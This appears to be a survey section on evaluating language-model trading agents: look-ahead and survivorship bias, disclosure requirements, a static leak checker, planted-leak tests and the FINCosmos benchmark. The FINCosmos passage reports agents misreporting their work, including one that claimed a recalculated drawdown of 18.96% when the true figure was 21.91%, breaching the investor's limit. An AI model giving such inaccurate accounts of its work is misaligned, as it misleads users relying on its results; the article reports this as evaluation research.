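Wang points out that each trading day happens only once. A model released next year cannot enter Alpha Arena's first season, and two agents that traded in different months faced different markets.

Researchers can save everything an agent saw and give it to a newer model. Barton and colleagues did this with 416 situations from their second fleet and found no significant difference in decision quality between three models. Such a replay is a backtest, and it is free of look-ahead bias from training data only for models whose training ended before the original trades.

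Records of finished contests can also become training data. Nof1 has published the prompts, reasoning and orders from Season 1.5, and news articles describe who won and how. A model trained on those pages could learn which trades made money and how prices moved. LiveTradeBench's 50-day test period already falls before the stated cutoff of GPT-5.5. To compare a new model fairly with the earlier contestants, researchers have to run them all in a new live test, which is possible only if the developers still offer the old versions.

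## What a reported backtest should disclose, and what can be checked

Live tests are slow and nobody can repeat them, so most evidence about trading agents comes from backtests. Readers of a backtest depend on what its authors disclose and what others can check.

### What published studies disclose

*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 164 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 that applied language models to finance. Only 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead bias, and 1.2% (two papers) mentioned survivorship bias, which arises when a test leaves out companies that failed or left the market. The review also covers financial tasks other than trading. Some of these, such as copying figures from a company report, leave little room for hindsight, so the share acknowledging look-ahead bias may be higher among papers where it matters.

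Xia and colleagues looked only at systems that place trades, and recorded which precautions the authors of each study reported:

| Reported in the study | Systems, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Chronological data split | 50 |
| Controls for survivorship bias | 48 |
| Trading costs | 47 |
| Rules for how orders fill | 47 |

These shares are much higher, but they depend on which studies a survey includes and how it classifies them. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) cites an earlier review of trading agents in which only a small minority of studies documented their data splits, costs or handling of survivorship. A chronological split, such as the one in FinMem's test, also does not protect against what the model has memorized from its training data.

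Kong and colleagues also surveyed 112 researchers and practitioners. Of the 50 who answered all the required questions, 74% said that ready-made tools for evaluating bias were scarce or non-existent. People who care about the problem were probably more likely to finish the survey, so the figure may be too high for the field as a whole.

### Requirements for a claim about live performance

Kong and colleagues propose a set of pass-or-fail requirements. If a backtest fails any of them, its authors may present it as a stress test or a proof of concept, but not as evidence of what the agent would earn in live trading. The main requirements are:

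- Authors disclose the latest date in the model's training text, including any fine-tuning, and choose a test period that respects it.
- Searches return only archived pages from before the simulated date. Authors log every prompt, retrieved document, tool output and decision time, so that an auditor can check individual trades.
- The agent chooses from the stocks that existed on each date. Authors report how many observations come from companies that later left the market, and show those results separately.
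- Authors replace the company's name in an otherwise unchanged prompt and check that facts about the original company do not carry over. They also give the model scrambled data, to see whether it still trades with confidence.
- The agent may decline to trade, and the scoring does not count this as a failure.
- Orders fill at the price available when the model finishes its answer, and the reported return is net of trading costs and the cost of running the model.

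The cost of running the model matters most for small accounts. An agent that makes 250 decisions a year at $0.50 each costs $125, which is 1.25% of a $10,000 account but only 0.0125% of a $1 million one.

The training-date requirement is hard to meet with a closed model because outsiders cannot confirm the developer's stated cutoff. Kong and colleagues therefore recommend validating results on open models.

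A strict pass-or-fail rule could also lead readers to ignore useful evidence. For example, the 20-year test of FinMem and FinAgent would fail because nearly all of the test period came before the training cutoff, but hindsight cannot explain the agents' poor results. Readers can still treat such a test as a stress test.

Kong and colleagues discuss the objection that accurate historical data is expensive, which puts smaller research groups at a disadvantage. They reply that researchers without the data should make narrower claims. This protects readers, but it leaves those groups unable to show when their agent is good.

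### A narrower claim

Ang, Azimbayev and Kim (2026) make a narrower claim of this kind in *The Self-Driving Portfolio*. They describe a system of 44 agents that forecast returns for 18 asset classes, build portfolios by 21 methods, and criticize and vote on one another's proposals. In March 2026 the system chose a portfolio with an expected return of 6.9% a year and an expected volatility of 7.5%.

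Ang and colleagues also calculated how those fixed weights would have performed from 1996 to 2026. The largest fall would have been 25.6%, compared with 34.3% for a benchmark of 60% equities and 40% bonds. They attribute the smaller fall to the portfolio's lower share of equities, not to the agents' skill. They say the calculation is not a backtest, though many papers would call it one, and that systems like theirs "cannot be completely backtested" because the models' training text contains market history.

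Their caution is appropriate, because the agents chose the weights at the end of the 30 years. The calculation describes the risk of one portfolio and does not show what the agents would have chosen in 1996. All three authors are co-founders of Altbridge, so they may have had a commercial reason to claim more. They say they reduce look-ahead bias with "proprietary techniques" where they can, but outsiders cannot judge how well undisclosed techniques work.

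Full records also allow authors to correct a claim later. When Roy and colleagues withdrew the first trading results of *MemGuard-Alpha*, they published a list of every changed figure and a script that recalculates each reported number. They also estimate that reliably detecting an improvement as large as the one they observed would take about 862 trading days of data, and they had 277.

### What software can certify

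A program can check part of a backtest without relying on its authors' account. Fonseca defines freedom from look-ahead as a property of the pipeline, the code that collects and processes the data for each decision. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two versions of market history that agree on everything available by time $t$ and may differ in any way afterwards. The pipeline's output $A_t$ must then be the same for both:

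$$D_{\le t} = D'_{\le t} \;\Rightarrow\; A_t(D) = A_t(D')$$

If someone replaces every price and headline after 3 March with random ones, the prompt for 3 March must not change. Computer security has a similar requirement, called non-interference, under which secret inputs (here, the future data) must not affect public outputs.

Look-ahead bias depends on when a piece of data became available, which can differ from the period it describes. For example, a statistics agency may publish the figure for first-quarter economic growth in late April. A pipeline that files the figure under March gives the agent information from the future.

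Fonseca proves that no program can tell, for every possible pipeline, whether it leaks future data. The problem arises when values in the data can determine when a record becomes available. For example, a pipeline could release tomorrow's price today only if some calculation finishes. A checker would then have to know whether the calculation finishes, and no general method can determine that for all calculations. A search can find a leak, but failing to find one does not prove that there is none.

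Most backtests avoid this difficulty because a fixed schedule determines when each record becomes available, regardless of the data's values. For such pipelines, Fonseca provides a checker that analyses the code without running it, in time proportional to the code's length. Fonseca proves that every pipeline the checker accepts is free of look-ahead, though it also rejects some harmless pipelines.

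In a test with 33 planted leaks, the checker missed none. A method that compares two runs on different data missed 18, and one that compares results from data processed in blocks of different sizes missed all 33. Fonseca's headline figures come from proprietary market data, so outsiders can rerun the method on synthetic data but cannot reproduce the exact figures.

Even a proof of this kind depends on correct timestamps. If a news supplier dates a headline three days early, the pipeline can follow its schedule and still show the headline too soon.

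### Planted leaks in rta-bench-1

Wang describes the look-ahead check in rta-bench-1 as a sampled test of Fonseca's property. The program takes a finished run and makes three copies of the market, each with a different cut day. In each copy, it replaces all prices and headlines after the cut with random ones, then replays the model's recorded replies, so the check needs no new calls to the model. Everything the agent saw up to the cut must stay byte-for-byte identical.

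To find out whether the check works, Wang planted four kinds of leak in 12 recorded runs, four from each of the three test periods. The original version placed the cuts at 30%, 55% and 80% of the period. Wang then moved each cut to the nearest day on which the agent made a decision:

| Planted leak | Caught with fixed cuts | Caught with cuts on decision days |
|---|---|---|
| News joined to prices by calendar date | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
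| Next day's return added to the prompt | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Headline times four hours early | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| One headline in 20 dated three days early | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

All 12 misses were in the 2026 runs. The agents made decisions only after every fifth close, and none of the three fixed cuts in 2026 fell on a decision day. A leak that lasts one evening changes what the agent sees at the cut only if the agent makes a decision that day. If cut days are chosen at random on such a schedule, the chance that none of the three falls on a decision day is about half. The check raised no false alarms in 24 replays without a planted leak.

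When the cuts fell on decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks. But it samples only three dates per run, so it could miss an error that affects a single headline on another day. Like Fonseca's checker, it also cannot detect a wrong date in the original news feed.

Neither method can reveal what the model remembers from training. Wang's check passed all 109 recorded runs from the main study and the test without news, including GPT-5.6 Luna's runs on 2022, even though that model recalled that year's stock moves well. The check only replays answers the model has already given, and randomizing the market after the cut does not change what the model learned in training.

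Fonseca also notes that inspecting the code cannot rule out leaks from a model's training text. One could treat the model's weights as another input, available only from the date of the latest training text. Every pre-cutoff backtest would then fail the test. That would be a correct warning, but it would not show whether the model's memory of its training text had affected any trade.

### Backtests that agents build themselves

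Some users now ask a general-purpose agent to find the data, write the backtest and report the results. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably agents do this. A language model plays an investor who has a trading strategy in mind but reveals its details only when asked. The agent must work out the strategy, collect data from the web, and use nothing dated after a set day. This data cutoff is unrelated to the model's training cutoff.

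Programs then check what the agent delivers, which fails if it includes even one row of data from after the cutoff. Every order must fill on a later date than the signal that caused it, and any company figures used for a purchase must have been public by then. The programs also recalculate the returns from the trade log and compare them with the reported returns.

Four agents, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, attempted ten tasks three times each. A model without tools attempted the same tasks. None of the 150 sessions met all the requirements. The results for the 120 agent sessions were:

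| Requirement | Sessions that met it | Sessions that met it and every requirement above |
|---|---|---|
| The strategy is the one the investor wanted | 25 | 25 |
| The data stay within the cutoff | 55 | 15 |
| Orders fill after their signals | 63 | 14 |
| The trades reproduce the reported returns | 0 | 0 |

An agent scores zero if it uses future information or if it delivers nothing checkable, so the third row does not show that the other 57 sessions used future information. Some of them may only have lacked the necessary records.

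The simulated investor was satisfied in 35 of the 150 sessions, but all 35 failed at least one program check. In 29 of these sessions, the agent left out the trade log or the prices. In 15, it used data from after the cutoff or filled orders too early. In one satisfied session, Kimi Code reported a maximum drawdown of 18.96% and said it had recalculated the figure from its own account values. The drawdown calculated from those values was 21.91%, above the investor's 20% limit.

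The rate of complete failure partly reflects strict rules and short time limits. Nearly every agent session failed two checks on the completeness of the records, and two sessions would have passed without those checks. About 70% of the agents' turns hit the five-minute limit. Still, two financial experts who reviewed 60 of the failed sessions blamed the agent in 53 of them.

The requirements can also be met. A version of Claude Code that kept notes between attempts eventually passed all ten tasks, after a median of 34.5 sessions each. It received detailed feedback after every attempt, which an ordinary user could not provide.

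A session could pass every check on its data, trades and returns and still contain hindsight from the model's training. Agents asked about only 54% to 64% of the details the investor had not mentioned, and had to fill in the rest. An agent could choose a setting because the model's training data showed what worked in the test period.

### What to look for in a report

- The exact model version, its training cutoff, and separate results for later dates. Checks on the data cannot detect memory in the weights.
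- A recall probe covering the test period, or a LAP regression if there are enough forecasts. Stated cutoffs can be wrong by months.
- The time at which each input becomes visible, and the price at which orders fill. Joining news by calendar date made a losing rule look profitable in Wang's data.
- Evidence that the look-ahead check catches planted leaks on the days when the agent trades. Otherwise a pass may only mean that the check tested the wrong days.
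- The list of stocks as it stood on each date, including companies that later failed. A list of today's largest companies favours past winners.
- Alpha, beta and the buy-and-hold return for the same days. A high return may come only from holding stocks in a rising market.
- The number of runs and of versions tried, with the spread of their results. The best of many attempts can look good by luck.
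- A trade log with prices, and returns after trading and model costs. Without the log, nobody can recalculate the reported return.
- For a live test, the settings and end date fixed before the first trade. Otherwise the researchers can stop at a favourable moment.
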